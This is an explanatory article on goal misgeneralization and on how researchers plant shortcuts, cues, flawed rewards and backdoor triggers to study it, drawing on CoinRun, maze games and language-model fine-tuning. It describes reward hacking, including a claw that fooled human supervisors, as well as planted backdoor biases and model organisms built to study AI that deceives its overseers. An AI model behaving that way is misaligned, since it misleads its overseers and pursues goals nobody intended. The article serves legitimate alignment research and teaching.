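# Planting known shortcuts in training to study goal misgeneralization

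## What is goal misgeneralization, and why plant a shortcut to study it?

In 2022, researchers at the AI company DeepMind described an agent trained to visit coloured spheres in a simulated 3D world in the right order. During training, a partner bot visited the spheres in that order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers replaced the partner with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent still steered skilfully around obstacles, but it followed the new bot and accumulated penalties.

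Researchers call this failure *goal misgeneralization*. A trained model stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one, even though its training feedback was correct. The *intended goal* is what the designers wanted the model to learn, which here is to visit the spheres in order. Following the partner is a *proxy goal*, an unintended goal that leads to nearly the same behaviour as the intended one in training but different behaviour elsewhere. Two 2022 papers gave the idea its present form, and the language-model experiments of 2025 and 2026 still build on them.

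### Two definitions

Shah, Varma and colleagues reported the sphere case and supplied the name in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). Langosco, Koch and colleagues adopted the name in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), replacing their earlier term, "objective robustness failure". That paper defines goal misgeneralization only for reinforcement learning, in which a system takes actions and training adjusts it to earn more of a numerical reward.

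Langosco and colleagues start from a trajectory τ, the record of what the system does in one run, and compare two explanations of it. On one explanation the system is an "agent" that is trying to maximize some reward function R. On the other it is a "device", a mechanism that produces behaviour without optimizing anything. The probability of the trajectory under the agent explanation is a sum over all candidate reward functions, each weighted by its prior plausibility η:

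$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$$

A matching sum over candidate devices gives $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the system earns low reward in the new environment and, on average over its trajectories there, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$, meaning that the pursuit of some goal explains its behaviour better than undirected machinery does. The same quantities can be used to rank the goals it may be pursuing.

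This definition is tidy but leaves much to judgement. Researchers have to choose the priors, and Langosco and colleagues computed the sums explicitly only in a small grid world. In their larger games, they proposed a plausible proxy goal after watching the agent. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) also point out in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that the definition doesn't specify what counts as low reward.

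Shah and colleagues wanted a definition that covers any learning system, whether or not it uses reinforcement learning. They say a model misgeneralizes its goal when it "behaves as though it is optimizing an unintended goal, despite receiving correct feedback". The words "as though" mean that the model need not represent a goal internally or want anything. Unlike Langosco and colleagues, they also require that the model still be capable of the intended task in the new situation. They count a model as capable if a little further tuning would make it do the task well, though they call this definition of capability provisional.

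The definitions classify some failures differently. Suppose a game agent has learned to run to the end of every level, and a new level has its coin on a ledge the agent could not reach even if it tried. The agent gets little reward but is clearly pursuing a goal, so Langosco and colleagues would count this as goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues would call it a capability failure. Under their definition, an experimenter has to show that the model could have done what the designers wanted.

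### Two failures that look similar

The more familiar failure in new conditions is a loss of capability. When Shah and colleagues turned the sphere agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. This is misgeneralization, but no goal explains it. It was also less harmful, since an agent that does nothing or moves at random in this world usually scores 0 or 1, whereas the agent that followed the wrong bot got a large negative score. A remedy for capability failures could also make goal misgeneralization worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a system that plans with a learned model of its world. Improving that model should reduce capability failures, but the system might then plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

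*Reward hacking* means scoring well on a faulty reward in a way the designers did not want. Ngo and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment in which human supervisors rewarded a system for grabbing a ball with a claw. The system learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball so that it appeared to be grasping the ball, and the supervisors rewarded it by mistake. In the sphere world, by contrast, every reward was correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the same distinction, using "goal misspecification" when the goal that developers or users supply is an imperfect proxy and "goal misgeneralisation" when a model draws the wrong general lesson from its training data.

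### Why the training data cannot settle which goal a model learned

Training selects a model by its score on the training data. If two versions of a model score equally well on that data but would act differently elsewhere, the score does not favor either one.

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, trained language models on multiple-choice mathematics problems in which the correct answer was always option A. Every reward was factually correct, but a model that solved each problem would have earned the same reward for its choices as one that picked A without reading. A perfect training score therefore can't distinguish the two models. Only problems with the correct answer in another position can do that.

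*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) turned this argument into a theorem. It sorts the situations a system may meet, called levels, by whether they distinguish the proxy goal from the intended one. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy (a rule for choosing actions) that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. Such levels never provide a training signal against the proxy goal, however many are added. A level is *distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible return on the intended goal by more than an amount C.

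A handful of distinguishing levels may not be enough to prevent training from producing a policy that pursues the proxy goal. Suppose that a share α of the training levels is distinguishing, returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and training ends at some policy within ε of the best average return. A policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so its average loss is at most α. If α ≤ ε, training can end at that policy and count as a success. With ε at 0.02, for instance, this can happen even if 2% of the training levels penalize the proxy goal. In a new environment where a share β of the levels is distinguishing, such a policy can lose more than βC on average.

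Shah and colleagues had already seen something similar in a simple grid game. Their agent gained a point for each apple, lost one when a monster hit it, and gained nothing for picking up shields, which protected it from monsters. In the 25-step training episodes, monsters were almost always present, so shields were worth having. In 200-step episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, which meant it collected fewer apples. The training data contained enough information to tell the goals apart, because shields never earned a point, but an agent could ignore this and still score well. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, behaved as intended.

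The theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues shows only that a model can learn the wrong goal. Which goal it learns in a real training run depends on chance, such as the random starting values of its weights, and on the model's *inductive biases*, the kinds of solution that its architecture and training method favour. Langosco and colleagues expected models to learn a proxy goal when it is simpler to learn than the intended goal or brings more frequent reward. Because the training data alone can't settle which goal a model will learn, researchers need experiments to find out.

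### Why unplanned cases are hard to study

The obvious way to study goal misgeneralization is to collect cases from ordinary models. Shah and colleagues tried this with InstructGPT, a language model trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. The model still gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues conjectured that the training questions had been mostly innocuous. For such questions, "give an informative answer" and "give an informative answer unless it would do harm" call for the same answers, so the model could have learned the wrong goal.

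Another possible explanation is that the people who rated answers during training preferred the harmful answer, because the developers had told them to put helpfulness first. In that case the feedback was wrong, and the model's behavior was not goal misgeneralization. One of the developers guessed, in private communication, that ratings of such answers had been noisy. Shah and colleagues did not decide between the two explanations.

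The proxy goal proposed for InstructGPT was a conjecture, and outsiders could not examine the ratings that might have confirmed it. There was also no *control model*, a second InstructGPT that differed only in having seen plenty of harmful questions with correct ratings. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) gives much the same reasons for working with artificial cases, namely that the truth about naturally occurring failures is often unknown and other influences are difficult to control.

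Researchers can sometimes diagnose unplanned cases, however. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) note in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* that nobody designed the sphere agent's failure. The researchers could diagnose it because they ran the simulator and could swap one bot for another. They needed control over the training and the test, which is rarely available for a large commercial model.

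### What a planted shortcut supplies

Experimenters can secure that control by building the ambiguity themselves. A *planted shortcut* is a way to succeed without the intended skill, which they put into the training data or the reward on purpose. Often it relies on a *cue*, a feature of the input that predicts the right answer or the reward in training but has no bearing on the task, such as the position of the correct option. When every label or reward is correct and the cue predicts them as well as the intended goal does, the result is *confounded training*. (Experimenters can also plant a flaw in the reward, or train the unwanted behaviour into the model directly.)

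The first advantage of planting a shortcut is that researchers know in advance what it is. Mishra and colleagues did not have to guess what their models might have learned instead of mathematics, so they could write test questions where the cue pointed to a wrong answer.

Planting the shortcut also let the researchers run a proper control. They trained other models on the same questions and options, changing only the position of the correct answer, which was shuffled. A language model may already favour option A before the experiment, but that preference can't explain the gap if models from the confounded training choose A far more often than the controls do.

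Planting a shortcut also lets the experimenter control the *counterexample rate*, the share of training examples in which the cue and the intended goal disagree. The rate was zero in the confounded training of Mishra and colleagues, but an experimenter can raise it in steps to see when the model stops relying on the cue. Langosco and colleagues did this in the platform game CoinRun by moving the coin away from its usual place in a varying share of levels. When a shortcut is unplanned, researchers can't set the rate and often don't know what it is.

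A drawback of planting a shortcut is that the results provide no evidence of how often such shortcuts arise on their own. Shah and colleagues said the same about the examples they had designed.

### Model organisms and their uses

Biologists study fruit flies and mice partly because they are easier to experiment on than people. Hubinger and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to AI in *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a research agenda written at Anthropic. A *model organism* here is a model to which researchers deliberately give an unwanted property so that they can study it. Hubinger and colleagues had grave failures in mind, especially models that deceive their overseers. They proposed starting with deliberately flawed models because a model skilled at deception would escape detection, leaving researchers with no confirmed cases to learn from. The term now also covers milder faults. Wang,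 Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, apply it to any language model deliberately fine-tuned to show a specific behaviour, including reliance on a spurious correlation.

The 2023 agenda describes three uses that also apply to planted shortcuts. The most modest is to show that a failure can happen. A behaviour that experimenters trained in explicitly shows only that the model is capable of it, while one that appears despite efforts to prevent it is evidence about real risk. The second use is to find causes by varying one feature of the training at a time and recording when the failure appears. The third is to test tools and remedies. For example, Wang and colleagues trained models to favour a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis when the patient was a woman, then tested whether an auditor could discover the bias. Because they had planted the bias, they could tell whether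 the auditor was right. However, success on a planted fault carries over to real faults only if the two are alike.

Researchers usually plant shortcuts in language models during *fine-tuning*, the further training of an existing model. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to reproduce example answers, so the shortcut is in the examples. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score can come from a reward model fitted to human rankings or from fixed rules that check whether an answer is correct (Türkoğlu, 2026, *Large Language Models*). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method of the same name (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. In DPO, the shortcut can be any feature that the preferred answers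 share.

Any of these methods can use *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which freezes the model's existing weights and trains small added matrices instead. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, *LoRA* (2021) reported a 10,000-fold cut in trainable parameters. Such reductions make it practical to train many organisms and their controls. Africa and Mani used LoRA to build 108 of them, from models of 7 to 70 billion parameters.

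## How is an experiment with a planted shortcut designed and read?

*Of Chains and Gains* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with all the usual parts of a planted-shortcut experiment. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts both images and text, to rate the quality of artificially degraded photographs. A rating earned reward if it was close enough to the average rating human viewers had given the same picture. The researchers also added a cue to the prompts to test whether the model would learn to judge the pictures or to read the cue.

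### Building the experiment

The experimenters first choose an intended goal and a cue. In the study by Li and colleagues, the intended goal was to rate each picture by how it looks. The researchers tried four cues in separate runs, each with a "good" and a "bad" version: the letter A or B, a statement that the picture came from a good or a bad source, a preliminary rating of 4.50 or 1.50, and a neutral sentence that appeared eight times or only once. All four cues were text in the prompt, so the researchers could add, remove or swap them without changing the picture or its human rating.

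Next, the experimenters correlate the cue with the intended goal in the training data. Li and colleagues paired the good version with highly rated pictures and the bad version with poorly rated ones about 90% of the time. Every reward stayed correct, so a model that relied on the cue alone would have lost reward on the remaining 10% or so, which were counterexamples.

The counterexample rate determines how strongly training discourages the shortcut, and without counterexamples training doesn't discourage it at all. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, whose theorem concerns rare counterexamples, varied the rate in their maze games from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 and added runs at 0 and 100%. Some test mazes had no solution, so even a perfect agent would have fallen short of a full score. The run at 100%, in which the agent trained only on counterexamples, gave a realistic estimate of the best possible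 score.

The control model then goes through the same training without the link between cue and answer. Li and colleagues used the same pictures in the same order, with the same settings, but shuffled the cues at random. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, studied agents that make needless web searches when a prompt contains a certain tag. They trained one control on the same questions without the tag, and also tested the original model before any training. A shuffled control can learn during training that the cue doesn't predict the answer, whereas a control trained without cues first encounters the cue in the test. The same trained model may therefore look more dependent on the cue when compared with a shuffled control.

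Finally, the researchers run the *conflict test*, which tests both models on new inputs where the cue and the intended goal call for different behaviour. Li and colleagues tested their models with the cues aligned as in training, shuffled, reversed and absent. They measured how closely the models' ranking of the pictures matched the human ranking, on a scale where 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the opposite order. When the cue was prompt length and matched the training pattern, the model from the correlated training scored 0.891 and the control 0.822, so the aligned test alone would have made the model with the shortcut look like the better judge of pictures. With the cue reversed, the scores were 0.594 and 0.825.

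### The two-by-two grid

The prompt-length experiment fits into a small grid:

| | Long prompt | Short prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Good picture | Training | Conflict test |
| Bad picture | Conflict test | Training |

In the two training cells, judging the picture and going by the length of the prompt give the same rating. In the other two cells they give opposite ratings, so the experimenters hold those cells out. If the counterexample rate is above zero, a few training items also come from those cells.

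Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, call the training cells the diagonal, and they use larger grids with K features that take L values each. To find out which feature a model f has learned, they label every cell by feature k and calculate how often the model agrees with that labelling:

$$A_k(f) = \Pr\left[f(x) = v_k(x)\right]$$

Here x is an input drawn evenly from all the cells of the grid, and v_k(x) is the value of its feature k. A model that relies on only one feature scores 1 for that feature and 1/L for each of the others. In a two-by-two grid, a model that follows only the cue scores 100% for the cue and 50% for the intended feature, because the two agree in half the cells. On the conflict cells alone, it scores 100% for the cue and 0% for the intended feature.

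The grid can separate only the features on its axes. Scimeca and colleagues trained models on photographs of faces, found that neither age nor gender nor ethnicity fully explained the models' perfect accuracy on the diagonal, and suspected another, unlabelled cue. A proxy goal can be ambiguous in the same way. Langosco and colleagues needed extra tests to find out whether their CoinRun agent was moving right or heading for the wall at the end of the level.

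### Four types of implant

A cue in confounded training, as in the picture-rating experiment, is one of four common ways to plant a shortcut.

In a game, the equivalent is a *distractor object*. In one of the mazes of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, a mouse earns reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which lies on a dish in most training levels. In those levels, going to the dish works as well as going to the cheese, but a test maze puts them in different places. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) uses distractors differently. Its agents learned to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, and some training mazes also held a second object that never affected the reward. The second object changes what the agent has to notice. If it is a black cross, for instance, the agent can identify the rewarded object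 only by its colour.

With a *flawed reward*, the shortcut is in the scoring rule. For example, if a grader gives full marks to any essay of more than 500 words, a long, empty essay scores as high as a good one, and training strengthens whatever habits produced it.

To plant a *backdoor*, the experimenters train the unwanted behaviour directly, together with a trigger that is meant to bring it out. The diagnostic bias that Wang and colleagues planted works much like this, with the patient's gender as the trigger. They measure two rates, one on inputs with the trigger and one on matching inputs without it:

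$$r = \Pr_{x \sim D_{\text{trig}}}\left[M(x) \in Y(x)\right], \qquad r_c = \Pr_{x \sim D_{\text{cff}}}\left[M(x) \in Y(x)\right]$$

M(x) is the model's output and Y(x) the set of outputs that count as the planted behaviour. Training has succeeded if r is high and r_c is low. If both are high, the model has simply learned to behave that way all the time. (Wang and colleagues also check whether the training damaged the model in other respects.)

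### Taught and untaught behaviour

The most important difference between these implants is what training rewards when the shortcut and the intended goal disagree.

| Implant | Rewarded behaviour when the two disagree | Meaning of shortcut-taking in such cases at test time |
|---|---|---|
| Cue in confounded training | None, or the intended behaviour in a few counterexamples | The model generalized to the cue |
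| Distractor object | None, or the intended behaviour in a few counterexamples | The model generalized to the object |
| Flawed reward | The shortcut | The model learned what the reward paid for |
| Backdoor trigger | The unwanted behaviour | The model learned what the examples contained |

In confounded training with no counterexamples, the model is never shown what to do when the cue is wrong. If it follows the cue in those cases, that shows how it generalizes, which is what goal misgeneralization is about. Cue-following is more striking when the training data did include counterexamples. Li and colleagues' models kept following the cue even though correct rewards had contradicted it on roughly a tenth of the pictures.

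A model with a backdoor has been trained to produce the unwanted behaviour. If it misbehaves when the trigger appears, that shows the training worked, but it reveals little about which goal a model would learn from ambiguous data. The same is true of a model trained on a flawed reward, if the test tasks have the same flaw. Neither case fits Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization, which requires correct feedback.

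Such experiments can still provide evidence about generalization if the test goes beyond what the model was taught. For example, a model that learned to pad essays for a careless grader might also start cutting corners in tasks with a sound reward, which its training never rewarded. Before treating a high rate of bad behaviour as evidence about generalization, a reader should therefore check whether training rewarded that behaviour on similar inputs.

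### Measuring how far a model follows the cue

The simplest measure is the rate of following the cue on conflict inputs. If C is the set of conflict inputs and c(x) is the answer the cue points to, the rate for a model M is

$$F(M) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x \in C}\mathbf{1}\left[M(x) = c(x)\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the model gives the cued answer and 0 otherwise. The effect of the planted correlation is the difference between the trained model and the control, F(M_trained) − F(M_control).

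A wrong answer that matches the cue doesn't always show that the model followed it, since the model may not have known the right answer. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, therefore counted only questions that the model answered correctly without the cue. Instead of planting a correlation, they studied hints that language models already tend to follow, such as "I believe the answer is B", and training methods intended to stop this. They also found that treating the first piece of text a model produces as its answer can mislead, because it disagreed with the answer in the full response on up to a fifth of prompts.

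Another approach is to give the model the same input with and without the cue. Yang and colleagues compare how often an agent chooses an unnecessary tool T in the two versions:

$$\Delta = \hat{\pi}(T \mid x, a) - \hat{\pi}(T \mid x)$$

Here x is the question, a is the cue, and $\hat{\pi}$ is the observed share of cases in which the agent uses the tool. Because the question stays the same, its difficulty can't explain the difference. This measure also picks up shortcuts that don't change the final answer, such as when an agent searches the web unnecessarily, ignores the results and solves the problem correctly. Li and colleagues did something similar by swapping the two versions of a cue on the same picture. On a scale from 1 to 5, the long prompt raised the average rating by 0.587 points in the correlated model and lowered it by 0.009 in the control.

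They also combined the aligned and reversed tests into one number, I. If m is the margin by which the correlated model beats the control in a test, measured by agreement with the human ratings, then

$$I = m_{\text{aligned}} - m_{\text{reversed}}$$

A model that had only become better at judging pictures would beat the control by the same margin in both tests, so *I* would be about zero. For prompt length, *I* was 0.069 − (−0.231) = 0.300.

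*Worst-group error* comes from older work on image and text classifiers. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divide the data into groups, one for each combination of label and cue, and look at the group on which the model does worst:

$$R_{\max}(\theta) = \max_{g \in G}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\left[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\right]$$

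Here θ stands for the model's weights, P_g for the inputs x and labels y in group g, and ℓ for the loss. If ℓ is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, R_max is the highest error rate in any cell of the grid. Sagawa and colleagues pasted photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto water or land backgrounds, usually the one that matched the bird's habitat. Of 4,795 training images, only 56 showed a waterbird on land. An ordinary classifier trained on the full training set had an average test error of 2.7% and a worst-group error of 40.0%.

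The same classifier had labelled every training image correctly, including all 56 of those waterbirds. It could fit the counterexamples without learning a rule that worked on new ones, so a perfect training score doesn't rule out a shortcut even when counterexamples are present. Worst-group error can also be high because a group's members are few or hard to recognize, so interpreting it requires a control model too.

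### An invented example

Suppose researchers train a model on 1,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each, and print a star next to one option in every question. (These numbers are invented.) The star marks the correct option in 980 questions and a wrong one in the other 20, so the counterexample rate is 2%. Each correct answer earns one point. A model that always picked the starred option without reading the question would earn 98% of the maximum reward, so it could gain at most two percentage points by learning to solve the questions instead.

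A control model trains on the same 1,000 questions, but with the star next to a random option. Both models then take a test of 100 new questions in which the star always marks a wrong option. The model trained with the shortcut picks the starred option 80 times, and the control picks it 12 times.

The cue-following rates are 80% and 12%, a difference of 68 percentage points. If the two sets of answers are independent, the 95% margin of error for this difference is about 10 points either way with 100 questions, so the choice of questions is very unlikely to explain the gap. Random guessing would pick the starred option about 25 times. The two models differed only in where the star appeared during training, so the researchers can conclude that the planted correlation made this model much more likely to follow the star, and that 20 counterexamples did not prevent this in this run.

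They can't yet conclude that the model learned the wrong goal in the sense of Shah and colleagues, because the 80 answers in the conflict test don't show whether it could have solved the questions. They could remove the star and ask the same 100 questions again. If the model now gets 85 right, it was able to solve most of them but didn't use that ability when the star marked a wrong answer. If it gets 30 right, it is barely better than guessing, and following the star may be the only thing it learned.

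The repeat without stars would also show how many of the 80 answers were due to the star, since the model would have chosen the same wrong option on some questions anyway. If it did so on 5 of them, the star would account for the other 75.

Even then, a rate of 80% could come from a model that uses the star on difficult questions and works out the easy ones, or from a model that follows it four times out of five regardless of difficulty. The researchers would have to sort the questions by difficulty to tell these two apart. They would need new training runs to learn what happens with 50 counterexamples, or with a less noticeable mark than a star.

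### Common misreadings

A low score on conflict inputs can come from lost competence or from a changed goal, and the score alone doesn't show which. Researchers who use games usually record the two separately. Langosco and colleagues counted how often their agent died or got stuck, separately from how often it reached the end of a level without the coin. They also allowed for coins collected by accident. Brown and Young gave their agents a choice of two objects and recorded a third outcome, in which the agent reached neither within 200 steps. Abdel Sadek and colleagues relied on a high score on the proxy goal as evidence of a changed goal, since a merely confused agent would do badly on both the proxy goal and the true one.

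In the picture-rating experiment, the test without cues measures how well each model judges pictures. The model that had learned to use prompt length scored 0.827, against 0.823 for its control, so it judged pictures just as well. The model trained with preliminary ratings scored 0.760, against 0.820 for its control, so it seems to have learned somewhat less about the pictures. Its poor result with reversed ratings probably reflects both the shortcut and this weaker skill.

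Researchers may also blame training for a bias that the base model already had. Before any training, Li and colleagues' model followed two of the four cues, the preliminary ratings and the statements about the source. Training with the planted correlation made it rely more on the preliminary ratings. The gap between its average ratings of the same picture under the high and the low preliminary rating grew from 0.820 points to 1.372. The model's score with reversed preliminary ratings rose from −0.315 to −0.011, which on its own might suggest that training had weakened the shortcut. In the control, the gap shrank to 0.007, so reinforcement learning on these pictures could evidently teach the model to ignore the number. Researchers would have missed this if they had compared the model from the correlated training only with the base model.

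A model's existing habits can also hide cue-following. One method that Gupta and colleagues tested left a small model answering D on 54% of the questions that contained no hint. A model that answers D whatever the user suggests will appear to resist every hint towards A, B or C. The researchers corrected for this with a stricter count and found that the method had removed only 18% of the model's hint-following for hints placed just after the options.

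Another risk is treating one training run as typical. Testing the same model on more questions does not reduce the uncertainty from its random starting weights. Scimeca and colleagues repeated their runs with 10 random initializations, and Gupta and colleagues mostly averaged over three. Yang and colleagues ran each condition once. Brown and Young also trained each agent with a single seed, though they argue that their many related training set-ups partly make up for this. Their argument supports conclusions about trends across the agents better than conclusions about any one agent.

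Li and colleagues trained one correlated model and one control for each cue. The controls scored between 0.814 and 0.825 across all four cues and all test arrangements, so the effect of 0.300 for prompt length is unlikely to be due to chance. The effect of 0.046 for the letters A and B is less certain without repeated runs.

Finally, a supposed cue may carry real information about the task. A statement that a picture comes from a bad source would be a sensible reason to expect a bad picture, and a preliminary rating might deserve some weight too. These two cues had by far the largest effects in the picture-rating experiment, with I at about 0.9 for each, but a model that relies on them may just be using relevant information from its prompt. The length of the prompt is not a sensible reason to expect a better or worse picture, so its smaller effect is clearer evidence that the model learned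 a shortcut.

Hints from users raise the same problem, because some of them are right. So Gupta and colleagues also tested hints that named the correct answer, on questions the model had got wrong on its own. On the smaller of their two models, training against wrong hints reduced how often the model followed correct hints by 1.10 to 1.32 times as much as it reduced how often it followed wrong ones. The models had learned to give all hints less weight, which would have looked like better judgement in a test with only wrong hints.

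## What did planted shortcuts show in game-playing agents?

CoinRun contained a shortcut before anyone set out to plant one. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to test whether agents can handle levels they have never seen. In each level, a character starts at the far left and must get past obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. Collecting the coin therefore requires the same behaviour as reaching the end of the level, however many levels the game generates.

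Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 such levels for 200 million steps, then tested them in levels where the coin lay at a random reachable spot. The agents still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The layout had varied a lot across the training levels, but the position of the coin had not varied at all.

Two proxy goals fit this behaviour: moving right and reaching the wall at the end of the level. To tell them apart, the researchers built levels in which the character could pass through the wall. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

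The network's second part, the *critic*, estimates future reward and guides the training of the part that picks the actions. Its estimate was highest when the character was touching the wall, before it had gone through. Seeing a coin made no discernible difference to the estimate. The part that picks the actions had learned to move right, the critic had learned to value the wall, and neither had learned to value the coin. It may therefore be a mistake to look for a single goal that an agent has learned.

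### Mazes, keys and chests

Langosco and colleagues planted the remaining shortcuts by modifying other games. In one maze, a mouse earned reward for reaching cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When the researchers moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner.

A second maze removed position as a cue. In training, the reward was a yellow diagonal line at a random spot. The test mazes held a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so the agent had to choose by colour or shape. It chose the yellow gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding mazes where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. This is hard to call an error, because nothing in training had settled whether colour or shape mattered. Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralization only if the designers meant the agent to collect lines. The result does show a preference for colour. Brown and Young later studied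 such preferences, along with training in stages, in much more detail.

In the last game, the agent collected keys to open chests. Each key opened one chest, and only opening chests earned reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen.

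Unlike the corner and the right-hand wall, keys were useful in training, because the agent needed them to earn any reward. Langosco and colleagues suggest that collecting keys was easier to learn than opening chests because the agent succeeded at it more often. If so, a useful step towards the intended goal can become the proxy goal.

### How many counterexamples does it take?

Langosco and colleagues then trained a series of CoinRun agents, each with the coin placed at random in a larger share of its training levels. Moving the coin in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and moving it in more levels reduced the failure further.

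The shortcut was harder to remove in the maze with the cheese in the corner. The researchers placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and enlarged the region step by step. The mouse did better as the region grew, but it kept relying on location until the region was quite large. This somewhat surprised the researchers, since going to the corner no longer always led to the cheese.

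Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment with a different reinforcement-learning algorithm, a network with memory and 10 random seeds. Their agents failed the same way when the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the result does not depend on one training method. When they spread the training coins over the rightmost 20% of the level, the agents learned to collect coins anywhere.

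Shah and colleagues placed coins at intervals of 10% of the level's length, so a coin in the rightmost 20% could lie at 80%, 90% or 100%. About two training levels in three therefore had the coin short of the end. These counterexamples were common, but they kept the coin near the end. Langosco and colleagues used rare counterexamples that could put the coin anywhere. Both worked in CoinRun.

### Coins collected by accident

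Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a standard agent in *CoinRun* with the coin always at the end of the level, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin at random positions. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. This score doesn't show that the agent had mostly learned to collect coins, because a character running through a level will hit some coins without aiming for them.

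The researchers then ran an untrained baseline agent that switched at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and to the right. It got the coin in 55.50% of levels.

The difference is only 3.63 percentage points, and it may not come from pursuing the coin. The trained agent had learned to avoid monsters and lava, so it would survive longer and pass more coins. Armstrong and colleagues think this could plausibly explain the whole gap. They also show a level in which the agent keeps jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

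The failure rate also has to be compared with the baseline. The trained agent missed the coin in about 41% of levels, and the baseline, which ignored the coin, missed it in 44.5%. Because the two rates are so close, the 41% figure doesn't show that the trained agent pursued the wrong goal less than half the time.

A random mover is a crude baseline because it is also less skilled than the trained agent. Hiding the coin from the trained agent is a better test because it holds skill constant. Shah and colleagues did this and found that their original agent earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible. Langosco and colleagues also estimated how often an agent would run into an invisible coin. Their agents missed the real coin somewhat less often than this estimate implied, even with no counterexamples in training, so the coin may have influenced them slightly. The figures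 from the different studies can't be compared directly. Armstrong and colleagues note that their score is quite different from the earlier one, and that one of the earlier researchers confirmed using a different baseline.

Armstrong and colleagues tested their proprietary method, ACE, which forms two hypotheses about what the reward is for. An agent that pursued both got the coin in 65.42% of levels, and an agent for which a human had picked the right hypothesis got it in 71.70%. These results clearly improve on the baseline but hardly justify the claim to have solved the problem, since the better agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins. ACE also had an advantage over the standard agent because it explored levels with displaced coins before the test, though without reward.

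### Training against the worst case

Experimenters can easily add counterexamples when they planted the shortcut and know what to vary. Abdel Sadek and colleagues wanted a training method that would find the useful levels without anyone having to specify the proxy goal.

They call the problem a *proxy-distinguishing distribution shift*. Distinguishing levels, where an agent can be penalized for pursuing the proxy goal, make up a share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the levels the agent meets after training. The dangerous case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

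An agent that runs right may still hit the coin in a distinguishing level, so not every such level penalizes pursuing the proxy goal. This makes the 2% result in CoinRun more striking. If an agent running right misses a randomly placed coin about 44% of the time, as the baseline of Armstrong and colleagues did, then fewer than 1 in 100 training levels penalized it for ignoring the coin.

Their Theorem 1 shows that if α ≤ ε, ordinary training, which maximizes average return to within a tolerance ε, can end at a policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere. The policy's failures in rare levels lower the average too little to exceed that tolerance.

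Theorem 2 concerns a different training objective, based on *regret*. The regret of a policy π in a level θ is the gap between its return V on the intended goal and the best return possible there:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

Instead of averaging over a fixed mix of levels, *minimax expected regret* looks for the policy whose regret is smallest on the mix Λ that is worst for it:

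$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\Lambda}\, G(\pi;\Lambda)$$

If an adversary chose the levels and the mouse always went to the corner, the adversary would put the cheese elsewhere. The mouse's regret would then stay high until it learned to follow the cheese.

The proof is short. The policy can observe the whole level, so a single policy can be optimal in every level at once, with zero regret everywhere. The lowest possible worst-case regret is therefore zero. A training run that ends within ε of it has an expected regret of at most ε on every mix of levels, including whatever mix comes after training:

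$$V(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{deploy}}) \ge \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\Lambda_{\text{deploy}}) - \varepsilon$$

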